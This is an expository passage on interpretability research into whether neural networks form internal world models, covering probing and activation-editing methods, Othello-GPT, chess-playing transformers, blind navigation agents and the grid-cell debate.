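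Interventions can also help to choose between rival descriptions of a network. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studied language models predicting sequences from a hidden random process. Probes could read quantities that different algorithms would compute, so the models' activity was consistent with several algorithms. For one of the two types of sequence, editing one algorithm's quantities had a clearly stronger effect than editing those of the others. For the other type, the edits all had strong effects and so could not show which algorithm best described the models.

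### How a successful edit can mislead

To establish causality, Li and colleagues recommend testing the model on activity that no input produces, but a network may work differently outside its normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an edit can leave that range. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers and normally lies within a circle of radius r around zero. A researcher takes the first number from a normal run at (r, 0) and the second from a normal run at (0, r). The combination, (r, r), is r√2 from the centre and so falls outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common editing methods pushed the activity of real networks away from its normal distribution. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways that the network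 does not normally use.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a drastic edit to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This is clear evidence that the feature affects the output, but weaker evidence of what it does at ordinary strength.

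Small edits can mislead as well. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a toy network that passes a number x through three hidden units. Unit 1 copies x but has no connection to the output, unit 2 is always 0, and unit 3 copies x and passes it on. With suitable weights, the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

For x = 3, the units are at (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. A researcher takes a run with x = 5 and copies from it only the part of the activity in which units 1 and 2 rise together. The units move to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 + 3 = 5. The edit produced the output expected for x = 5 by activating unit 2, which is never active normally, and left unit 3 unchanged, so its apparent success is misleading. The researcher can show this by removing unit 1 from the edit, since unit 1 has no connection to the output. Copying unit 2 alone has no effect,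 because it is 0 in both runs.

In a real network, one warning sign is that editing part of a component's activity has a larger effect than replacing all of it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which an edit along a single direction reduced a language model's preference for one answer over another by 46.7%, while replacing the component's entire activity changed it by only 8%.

Researchers disagree about how often edits to a network's activity produce the expected answer through pathways that are normally silent. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways that stayed silent on all the test sentences in four language models. Among edits that produced the expected answer, the distance between edited and normal activity poorly predicted which ones had worked through a planted pathway, and on a task about "he" and "she" it did worse than chance. In the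 unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on individual units being outside their normal range. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successful edits found by one specially restricted search did. This check can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range, so there may be further cases.

### Is the test circular?

Richens and colleagues raise a more basic objection to testing for a world model by editing a network's encoded state. A researcher who makes such an edit expects the network to respond as if the world had changed accordingly. They argue that this assumes the agent behaves competently under such changes, which amounts to assuming that it has a causal world model. Using consistent responses to establish that the model exists therefore "risks circular reasoning". They also note that when a researcher trains a probe on labelled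 states, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

The objection is too strong if the researcher chooses the edit before observing the response, because competent behaviour is then a finding rather than an assumption. The corridor network could have continued to predict no wall after the edit, and an edit of this kind did fail in Gemma. A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the network may have a model but be unable to work properly with the altered activity.

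Training the edit itself to produce the expected response risks making the evidence circular. Liu and Chen cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that a flexible enough mapping can align any network with any algorithm. In Liu and Chen's own experiments on the "he" and "she" task, most edits found by such a search worked mainly through the planted pathways, at least when those pathways were of the more visible kinds. It is safer to derive the edit from a probe for the present position and then test it on something the probe never learned, such as where the network predicts a wall two moves later.

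### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on philosophical accounts of representation to propose three criteria for when a neural network's internal activity represents a property. The activity must carry *information* about the property, the network must *use* that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activity to *misrepresent* the property.

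A successful probe is evidence that a network's activity contains certain information. To test whether the network uses that information, a researcher removes it, leaves the rest of the activity unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If an edit removes the information that the subject is singular, the two should move towards 50% each. If the model switches to "was" and "were" but still strongly prefers the singular, the edit has disturbed something else. Harding therefore recommends also training probes for other properties and checking that their readings stay roughly the same after the edit. Researchers can't do this for every property, so the evidence that a network uses the information is always a matter of degree.

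Researchers can test for misrepresentation by examining the network's mistakes. Suppose the robot is at position 5, where there is a wall on the right, but the network predicts no wall and the probe reads 4. The researchers then edit the network's activity until the probe reads 5. If the network now predicts the wall, the original error came from a false representation of the position. If it doesn't, the error probably had another cause.

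*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts criteria close to Harding's first two but rejects the third. It argues that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error. Mistakes are still valuable evidence. When the network is right, its encoded position matches the real one, so it is hard to tell which one its output follows. A mistake in which the output follows the encoded position instead of the real one separates the two without anyone pushing the network's activity out of the normal range.

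### A ladder of claims

Claims about world models differ in strength, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence in the corridor |
|---|---|
| The state can be decoded. | A simple probe reads the position from the activity, and does clearly worse on the raw moves, an untrained network and a control task. |
| Editing the state changes behaviour. | After an edit from 3 to 5, the network predicts a wall on the right, and unrelated outputs stay the same. |
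| The network predicts transitions. | Before the robot moves, the activity encodes where L and R would each lead, and an edit to the present position shifts both predictions correctly. |
| The network plans with its predictions. | A robot looking for its charger changes its move when someone edits the predicted result of that move but not its present position. |

The first two claims are about a state representation, and the third is about a transition model. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, say that a network has a world model in the weak sense if the state can be decoded. The strong sense also requires that the model be coherent, that the network use it causally, and that it support generalization to new situations. The best-known evidence for the second claim comes from Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board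 game Othello. Behavioural tests can add evidence for any of these claims, particularly on coherence, but they cannot locate a model inside the network.

A network can meet the second standard without meeting the third, as the vacuum cleaner did when it used its encoded position to look up actions in a table. It can also meet the third without meeting the fourth, as DreamerV3 does.

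## Does a network trained on game moves learn the board?

The corridor was small enough to work out by hand what a network would need to know. Board games are larger, but researchers can still check this because the rules determine the exact position after every move. They can also train a network on lists of moves without ever showing it the board. Most of this work uses Othello or chess.

### Othello as a list of moves

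In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the four central squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all the trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

A transcript lists only the tiles on which the players placed discs, with no colours and no captures. Suppose White starts on D5 and E4 and Black on D4 and E5, with letters for rows and numbers for columns:

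| Moves so far | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | black | white |
| C5 | black | black |
| C5, C6 | black | white |
| C5, C4 | white | black |

Black's move to C5 captures D5, which now lies between black discs on C5 and E5. If White replies with C6, D5 turns white again, along a diagonal. If White replies with C4, D5 stays black and D4 changes instead. The list of moves doesn't record these changes to D4 and D5. Forty moves later, a disc may have changed colour many times. Each capture depends on the colours along a whole line, which depend on earlier captures.

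Empty tiles are much easier to identify than the colours of occupied ones, since a tile outside the centre is empty until the transcript names it. Even a linear probe on the raw moves could find the empty tiles, so the colours are the real test of whether the network has learned the board.

### Decoding and editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game transcript, not to win. Each move was represented by one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each tile that starts empty, so the input did not indicate that C4 is next to D4, or that there was a board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Another used a set of about 140,000 championship games, some of which were held back for testing.

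After training on random games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. For the version trained on championship games, the rate was 5.17%. To check whether the network had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another version without the quarter of possible games that open with C5. That version's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

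They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. The table gives the error rate at each network's best layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

About 53% of the tiles in the test data were empty. A probe that identified every empty tile and assigned colours to the rest at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, so the linear probes had identified hardly any colours. Probes with a hidden layer identified nearly all the colours from the network trained on random games. The same kind of probe identified almost none from the untrained network, so most of the result must have come from training.

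Li and colleagues next picked a tile, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe classified the tile as black, leaving the list of moves unchanged. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also draw on unedited activity from earlier moves and can partly restore the original reading. They therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth to the last.

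To score the result, they compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves. They counted the illegal moves it included plus the legal ones it left out, so each wrong move adds two errors. On 1,000 altered boards that could occur in a game, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, which is about one wrong move in every 17 positions. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

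The result for unreachable boards is especially good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board state. No training game contained these boards, so the network can't have stored their legal moves. The probe was trained only to read the contents of tiles, yet editing the network's activations to change that reading changed a whole set of predicted moves in the way the rules require. An edit that simply disrupted the network would be unlikely to get several moves right at once. The representation also appears to be emergent, since the legal moves the network was trained to predict do not determine the board.

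Edits of this kind can also show which tiles matter for a particular prediction. In the network trained on random games, the tiles that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other tiles mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned from people who were trying to win.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the difficulty lay in the labels. Instead of black and white, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then worked better than the earlier probes with a hidden layer:

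| Probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear; black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer; black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear; mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The choice of labels determines whether a linear probe can work. Suppose the network encodes a disc as m = 1 for mine and m = −1 for yours, and the turn as t = 1 when Black is about to move and t = −1 when White is. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ, so its colour is the product m × t. As in the corridor with walls, a linear probe fails because its scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have the same total as its scores for the two white cases, so it can't score both black cases above both white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and the earlier probes probably did so, translating the network's code into the researchers' chosen labels.

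Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. The rules of capture are the same for both players, so a network that encodes pieces as mine and yours can use the same computation on every turn, even though a person looking at the board would naturally label them black and white. Their other example is gravitational force, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a network that calculated this force had a neuron for the squared distance, it would be hard to say whether the network represented distance nonlinearly or a more useful quantity linearly.

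A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong description. With enough attempts some description may fit by luck, but the new labels have independent support from interventions. To change a disc from yours to mine, Nanda and colleagues simply added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction p to the network's activity x at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the more elaborate edits of 2022. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of only 0.02 errors.

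They also found a direction in the network's activations that encodes which discs the latest move flipped, and editing it changed the predicted moves. But this direction encodes a change that has already happened, and none of these experiments tested for a transition model.

### What seven language models have in common

Probes need labelled boards, so the labels may still supply some of the structure the probes find. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid using labels. They trained seven language models on Othello transcripts: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary language did not consistently help and sometimes made the results worse.

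Yuan and Søgaard report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", meaning that a model can identify the right positions on a board without training on labelled boards. Their main method gives two models the same games and searches for a linear map that turns one model's activity vectors into the other's. In the unsupervised version, the algorithm isn't given the pairs of vectors that belong to the same position. It first adjusts the map until a second network can no longer identify which model a vector came from, then refines the map by matching the closest vectors. The average similarity after this alignment was between 73% and 97%, depending on the models and the data.

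These results make it less likely that the earlier findings depend on one small network or on trained probes. They also fit the observation that the tile whose code is closest to the predicted move's is often next to it on the board, though nobody gave the models the layout. But the similarity scores compare models with each other, not with the true board. Two models may be similar because both learned the board, because they share heuristics, or because they reflect the same list of moves.

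The models that Yuan and Søgaard aligned had trained on only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, Bart and Mistral each made illegal moves about a third of the time, yet their unsupervised similarity was 97%. That similarity is very unlikely to reflect an accurate representation of the board that both models used well. Alignment also doesn't show whether a model uses what it represents, and the earlier interventions remain better evidence on that question.

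Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models to predict two moves in a row. Error rates rose to between 3% and 6%, even with the full set of random games. They take this as a sign that the models struggle to look further ahead. The result is puzzling, because once the first move is added to the list, predicting the second is the same task. If each prediction fails less than 0.1% of the time, at least one of the two should fail in less than about 0.2% of cases.

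### Chess

In chess, whether a move is legal depends on the type of piece as well as its position. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, found a way to test whether a network tracks the board without training a probe. They wrote each move as a starting square and a destination, so f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. If the list of moves ends with f1, the network has to predict the destination. Suppose there is a bishop on f1 and a pawn of the same colour on g2. Predicting g1 would suggest that the network had lost track of the type of piece, since bishops move diagonally, and predicting g2 would suggest that it had lost track of the pawn.

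A network trained on 15,000 games predicted a legal destination 74% of the time, and one trained on 200,000 games did so 98% of the time. The test positions came from 51 to 100 moves into a game, and none of the games leading to them appeared in the training data. When the researchers chose a different piece from the one the player had moved, the network trained on 200,000 games predicted a legal destination 92% of the time. The lower figure makes sense because the networks were trained on sensible games, which contain fewer examples of moves players wouldn't want to make.

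Toshniwal and colleagues also trained networks with the type of piece added to some moves at random. They could then enter "N", for knight, and see which starting square the network predicted for the move. After training on 200,000 games, it predicted a square holding a piece of the requested type at least 99.6% of the time. This is strong evidence that the network tracks pieces, and the result can't be due to a separate probe because the test doesn't use one. But the added letters gave the network some information about the board during training, and the test doesn't show how it tracks the pieces.

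Nanda and colleagues had obtained poor results with the Othello network trained on human games, which raised the question of whether networks form an internal board only after training on millions of random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset had been too small, and trained two networks on 16 million human chess games, one character at a time. Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy in the larger network, compared with 75% in an untrained one.

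For the intervention, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the network's activity. On a board without the piece, about 41% of the network's moves were legal before the edit and 92% were legal after it. Most of the illegal moves before the edit were moves of the missing piece.

Part of this improvement could have come from the edit simply discouraging the network from moving the pawn, which would increase the share of legal moves even if the network still treated the square as occupied. But Karvonen also found that on the *original* board, the share of legal moves fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, because the network now moved other pieces onto squares that were still occupied, such as a queen onto c2. That is what one would expect if the pawn had disappeared from the network's representation of the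 board. However, the edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

The network had also learned to estimate the players' skill. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69% for an untrained network. Estimating skill helps predict moves, since strong and weak players choose differently in the same position. Karvonen then changed the estimate by adding a "high skill" direction to the network's activity. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. Without the change, the network may have predicted more poor play because the random moves looked like poor play. In normal games, adding the direction raised the win rate only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it reduced the win rate to 11.9%.

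More recent work makes the chess results look less secure. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on six collections of games, using four training methods. An opponent playing White then chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Every network could be driven into illegal moves. One trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent, compared with 17% when White played the moves to which the network gave the highest probability.

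They also tried choosing the White move after which a probe misread the board most badly. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, this should be effective at causing illegal moves. It worked in 54% of games with the same network, compared with 67% when White's moves were chosen at random. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board has no causal role in predicting moves.

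This conflicts with Karvonen's result less than it seems. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, whereas Karvonen's probes were most accurate at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16. By the last layer, a network may have already used its representation of the board and retain only a trace of it. Even so, Balogh and Jelasity's work shows that a network can follow the rules well enough for ordinary games and still be easily led into errors.

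*Chess-World-Model* (2026) provides a benchmark of ten million games for comparing architectures. The networks train directly on the board, so the benchmark can show which architectures are able to track a position, but not whether networks learn to do so without being given the position.

### A bag of heuristics

Experiments on Othello-GPT show that it represents the board internally and uses that representation, but not how it computes it. In 2024, jylin04 and colleagues proposed an answer in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a training programme led by Neel Nanda. They suggest that the network combines many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board, rather than following a general procedure for updating the board.

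One rule applies when a player has just moved to A4, on the edge of the board, and the next two tiles in the column, B4 and C4, are filled. The network then shifts its reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is reasonable because the new disc must have captured something, quite possibly along that column. But the rule can also apply when those discs were not flipped. In such cases the network corrects the mistake in later layers, so it takes longer to reach the right colours. Its readings of many tiles move back and forth from layer to layer, as expected if it were adding up evidence from rules that are often but not always right.

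The network also seems to find legal moves by recognizing separate patterns of discs. A move is legal if a line of opposing discs leads from the empty tile to one of the player's own discs, and there are 1,036 such patterns on an Othello board. In layers 4 to 6, jylin04 and colleagues found neurons that recognized about 75% of the patterns almost perfectly, with each neuron handling patterns for a single tile. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corners are rarely playable early in the game, but has little to do with where the discs are.

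A network may sometimes predict legal moves without first working out the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete, correct board. Most empty tiles are playable late in the game, so a network can often predict legal moves from a few simple facts. The network still used its internal board, however, since edits to it in the second half of the game reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11.

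A sceptic could take all this as evidence against the claim that the network has learned a model of Othello. A person who understands capture can apply it anywhere on the board. If the network has one rule for the top of column 4 and another for the top of column 5, it must learn each from games in which that rule matters, and it may fail where it has had little practice. That could explain why a network with 25 million parameters still makes an occasional illegal move, when a short program would make none. Tests in which Othello networks fail to use the board on new tasks also support the sceptical reading.

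The word "heuristic" can mislead here, though, because it covers two kinds of rule. The heuristics in the corridor got the right answer without representing the robot's position, while the rule for A4 produces part of a board representation that later layers use. A network that builds this representation from rough rules still represents the state of the board.

A commenter on the report argues that a program for finding legal moves may be a few lines long, but a computer running it performs a long series of local checks. If a machine performed all of these checks in parallel, an observer would see many small operations that look unrelated and could easily miss the program behind them. The commenter would therefore judge the network by whether its rules have a short description. If the network has the same rule for every column, shifted by one tile, its thousands of rules may amount to one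 algorithm written out many times.

Another commenter argues that a transformer could hardly do it differently. The obvious method is to update the board after each move, which takes up to 60 steps in sequence, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers and processes all the moves in parallel. Suppose the board after move 20 is complete at layer 6. The network can use that board to compute the board after move 21 only after layer 6. In earlier layers it has to work with guesses based on half-finished versions of past boards.

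These replies defend the claim that Othello-GPT represents the state of the board, and the interventions support that claim regardless of how the network computes that state. The replies do not establish that the network has learned a general rule of capture. Because of the network's limitations, a systematic computation might look like a bag of heuristics, but we would still need evidence that the computation is systematic.

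### Tests of the two readings

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the network such rules can explain. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the tiles and the latest move, to predict its activity. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

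They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a tile playable, and compared positions where that pattern made the tile playable with positions where another pattern did. For the 48 tiles outside the centre, the probability of the move fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of the matching positions and 0.76% of the other positions. So the neurons do what their rules describe, but in most positions the network still gave the move a fair probability without them. Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms contribute, and cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not fit simple rules.

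Both sides can use this result. It confirms that much of the network consists of compact local rules, but nearly all of the tests in the trees are about what is on a tile, so these are mostly rules for reading the board. The rule-based neurons are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, which find legal moves. The earlier layers, which build the board and are the main subject of the dispute, appear to be more distributed.

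Two papers found more structure in the network's representation of the board than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports structure shared across tiles and colours in directions that linear probes treat as unrelated, such as those for "D5 is mine" and "E5 is mine". *MetaOthello* (2026) trained transformers on several versions of Othello at once. The networks developed one board representation for all of them, and a probe trained on one version could be used to edit the board in another, even when the two had different rules for updating it. A small, separate feature determined which rules the network applied where they conflicted.

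We would expect a shared code from a network that represents the board, since a loose collection of tricks for each game would be unlikely to converge on one. But this too is evidence about how the network represents the board, and thousands of local rules could still produce a well-organized representation. Li and colleagues, in the 2025 paper that defines a world model, credit Othello-GPT with one but note that it also uses brittle heuristics, so the world model explains only part of its behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz likewise expect higher-level mechanisms and heuristics to coexist in one network.

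A more direct test of a general capture rule would be to remove every training game with a certain kind of capture, such as one along the top of column 4, and see whether the trained network can still handle it. The network should succeed if it has a general rule and fail if it has a separate rule for each place. Removing the games that opened with C5 was a much weaker test, because the remaining games still included captures all over the board.

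## Do agents trained to navigate form maps?

A navigation agent, unlike Othello-GPT, has to reach a destination, so it has an obvious use for a map, as Tolman's rats did. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate houses they could not see, then examined what the agents' memories contained.

### Navigating blind

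Each run takes place in a simulated copy of a real house. The agent starts at a random spot and has to reach a point specified by coordinates, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees left or right, or stop. A run succeeds if the agent stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. The agent earns reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

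The agent has no camera and no sense of touch. Its inputs are the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, its previous action and a signal that the goal is near. A sensor supplies the position at every step by adding up the agent's movements. The agent can infer that it has hit a wall only when it tries to move forward and its position doesn't change as it should. Its network is an ordinary recurrent one, and nothing in its design or reward refers to a map. The network's memory holds 3,072 numbers and starts empty in every run.

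Wijmans and colleagues tested the agent in 18 houses it had never been in. They measured efficiency as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, counting failed runs as zero.

| Agent | Runs that reached the goal | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-following program | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The wall-following program heads for the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows the wall to the other side. Even though it was told whether to go left or right, it took longer paths than the blind agent.

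The blind agent almost never reached the goal without memory of earlier steps. Wijmans and colleagues varied how far back its memory could go, and performance improved as they raised the limit to about 1,000 steps, in which the agent covers 89 metres on average. The agent therefore uses information from much earlier in the run. Agents trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorized routes instead. They took almost perfect paths in that house but never reached the goal in a new one.

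### What is in the memory?

A linear probe of the blind agent's memory was 98% accurate at detecting whether the last action had caused a collision, compared with 50% for guessing. Wijmans and colleagues also trained a larger decoding network to draw a floor plan of everything within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, using only the agent's final memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans decoded from the memory of an untrained network led along the same paths. The plans were rough, since two shapes of equal size that shared half their area would score 33%.

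The decoded maps also partly reflect the decoder's training. Where the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as if the agent had been in a corridor. The decoder had trained on many floor plans, in which a second wall is likely.

In their other test, which doesn't need floor plans, one agent goes from a start to a goal, and then a second agent of the same design begins at the same start with a copy of the first agent's final memory. The second agent was trained in other houses to use such memories, with the same kind of reward, and its training doesn't affect what the first agent stores. The second agent reached the goal with an efficiency of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

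Only part of this gain comes from the memory. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 72% for efficiency, 13 points below those that inherited one, and this difference is the better measure of what the memory contributes. One reason for the rest of the gain is that the test leaves out runs in which the first agent failed. The memory of an untrained network gave no advantage over an empty one, so the ability to store something useful came from training.

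The inherited memory was just as useful for the journey back from the goal to the start, so the second agent was not simply replaying a recording. Most of its shortcuts left out the first agent's detours, but it also crossed areas where the first agent had never been, for instance by cutting diagonally across a room. These excursions were small. In runs where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path averaged 32 centimetres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, or 55 centimetres on the way back, which is one or two steps forward.

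The inheritance test is stronger evidence of a map than the decoded floor plans. A decoder trained on correct plans can extract information of no use to the agent, or add structure the memory lacks. In the inheritance test, the memory must be in a form that a network like the agent's own can act on, and no researcher decides in advance what a map should look like. But the second agent learned to read the memory during its own training, and the first agent may not use it in the same way. The experiment with limited memory shows that the first agent depends on old information, but not that this information takes the form of a map. Researchers could help test this by editing the memory so that a doorway appears closed and seeing whether the first agent goes another way.

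### What the memory loses

The first agent often went down a dead end and came back. Wijmans and colleagues marked these excursions by hand in 216 runs and found at least one in 62% of them, averaging about eight metres. They then trained decoders to predict the agent's earlier positions from its memory. The decoders did worse for positions on an excursion, so the memory seems to leave out these detours.

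If the goal stays the same, this is as harmless as ignoring the wall colours in the grid world, but it would be a disadvantage if the next goal were down the dead end.

The missing detours also suggest a more modest interpretation of the inheritance test, in which the memory contains only the route with its loops removed and some information about the free space on either side. Such a memory could explain most of the shortcuts and would work in both directions. Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They note that a stricter definition from neuroscience requires that an agent can reach its goal from any starting point, and that their results don't fully meet it. The second agents started only at one end of the first agent's journey.

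The results for agents with a depth camera were mixed. On the overlap measure, floor plans decoded from a trained agent's memory scored 40.1%, slightly below the 42.9% for an untrained network. On another measure, which gives free and blocked space equal weight, the trained agent scored 61.8% and the untrained network 53.1%. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution, which fits Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. Another possibility is that an agent with a camera keeps a sparser map that this decoder would miss, such as a list of which rooms connect.

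### Keeping track of position

The blind agents had a sensor that added up their movements. An animal in the dark has to do this itself, which is called *path integration*. If it moves a distance d in the direction θ, its coordinates change as follows:

- xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + dₜ cos θₜ
- yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + dₜ sin θₜ

A robot vacuum cleaner that rolls three metres east and four metres north from its charger ends up five metres away from it. The robot can't work out this distance from its last movement alone, since it could have made the same movement anywhere. If it can't see the charger and earns reward for returning, its network needs to keep a record of its movements. A recurrent network could in principle store every movement separately, but keeping a running total, which is called path integration, takes far less memory. The total gives the direction of the charger but no information about the walls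 in between, so path integration alone doesn't produce a map.

Wijmans and colleagues switched off the second agent's position sensor, leaving it with only the inherited memory and its own last action. After training with some extra reward for turning the right way, it could often complete trips of up to five metres.

### Grid cells and the argument about them

Mammals have neurons that seem well suited to path integration. A *grid cell* fires whenever the animal is at one of many places that together form a hexagonal lattice. Cells with the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, form a *module*, and an animal has several modules with different spacings. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain the advantage of using several modules. A corridor with 12 positions would need 12 cells if each cell stood for one place. Two modules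 that repeat every three and every four positions need only seven cells, because each position has its own combination of active cells. Updating is also easy, because one step to the right moves the activity to the next cell in each module, wherever the animal is.

In 2018 two groups reported grid-like patterns in trained networks. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) gave a network of 100 units a simulated animal's speed and direction and trained it to output the animal's coordinates. Some units became active at regularly spaced places, while others responded to walls or to parallel bands. The lattice depended on the shape of the arena and was rectangular in a square one, where that of real grid cells is usually hexagonal. In *Nature*, Andrea Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal patterns in a larger network. They wrote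 that such representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate" (quoted in Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*). If so, the task alone would be enough to produce the same internal code that evolved in animals.

To test this claim, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs. Most learned to track position to within ten centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide, but few had even one unit that passed a lenient test for grid-like activity. Whether a network did depended on the form of output the experimenters chose. Grids appeared when each output unit had to respond to one place and be suppressed in a ring around it. They did not appear when the response only had to fade smoothly with distance,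 or when networks were trained to output coordinates.

The mathematics explains why the ring matters. A smooth bump of width σ contains waves of every spatial frequency k, with strengths proportional to exp(−σ²k²/2). This is largest at k = 0, which means no repetition at all. Subtracting a wider bump creates the ring and mostly removes the low frequencies:

strength(k) = A exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − B exp(−σ₂²k²/2), with σ₂ larger than σ₁

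For suitable values of A and B, the peak is now at some frequency above zero. A network can reproduce such outputs efficiently by combining waves of about that frequency, and three of these waves, 60 degrees apart, form a hexagonal lattice. The experimenters' choice of output therefore also sets the spacing of the grid. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the networks formed only one module. They also found that the grids disappeared when the output units varied in the size and number of the places they responded to, as real neurons do, even though the networks tracked position just as well.

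Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) give the main defence in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They agree that the patterns in Banino's network were no more grid-like than smoothed noise, but argue that hexagonal grids arise reliably when units cannot have negative activity and the outputs have the suppressing ring. They consider both conditions biologically plausible. Removing the most grid-like units from their network damaged its information about position much more than removing other units did. But they obtained hexagonal grids in three kinds of network, one of which received no information about movement and did no path integration. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) take this to confirm that the outputs produce the grids and path integration does not. In a direct reply, the other side had assumed that Schaeffer's group was objecting to fine-tuning,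 but the group says its objection was always to outputs chosen to yield the desired result.

The critics are right about the original claim, since thousands of networks path-integrated without grids. But Dorrell and Whittington show that the task still helps align the grids that do form. Networks that only have to encode position can form hexagonal patterns, but the lattices of different units are rotated relative to one another. When the network must also path-integrate, the lattices line up into a module, as they do in animals. Dorrell and Whittington also describe trained networks that can path-integrate without their grid cells, because units with band-like patterns perform the path integration. This contrasts with Sorscher and colleagues' result, and means that a striking pattern in a unit's activity isn't enough to tell whether the network depends on it.

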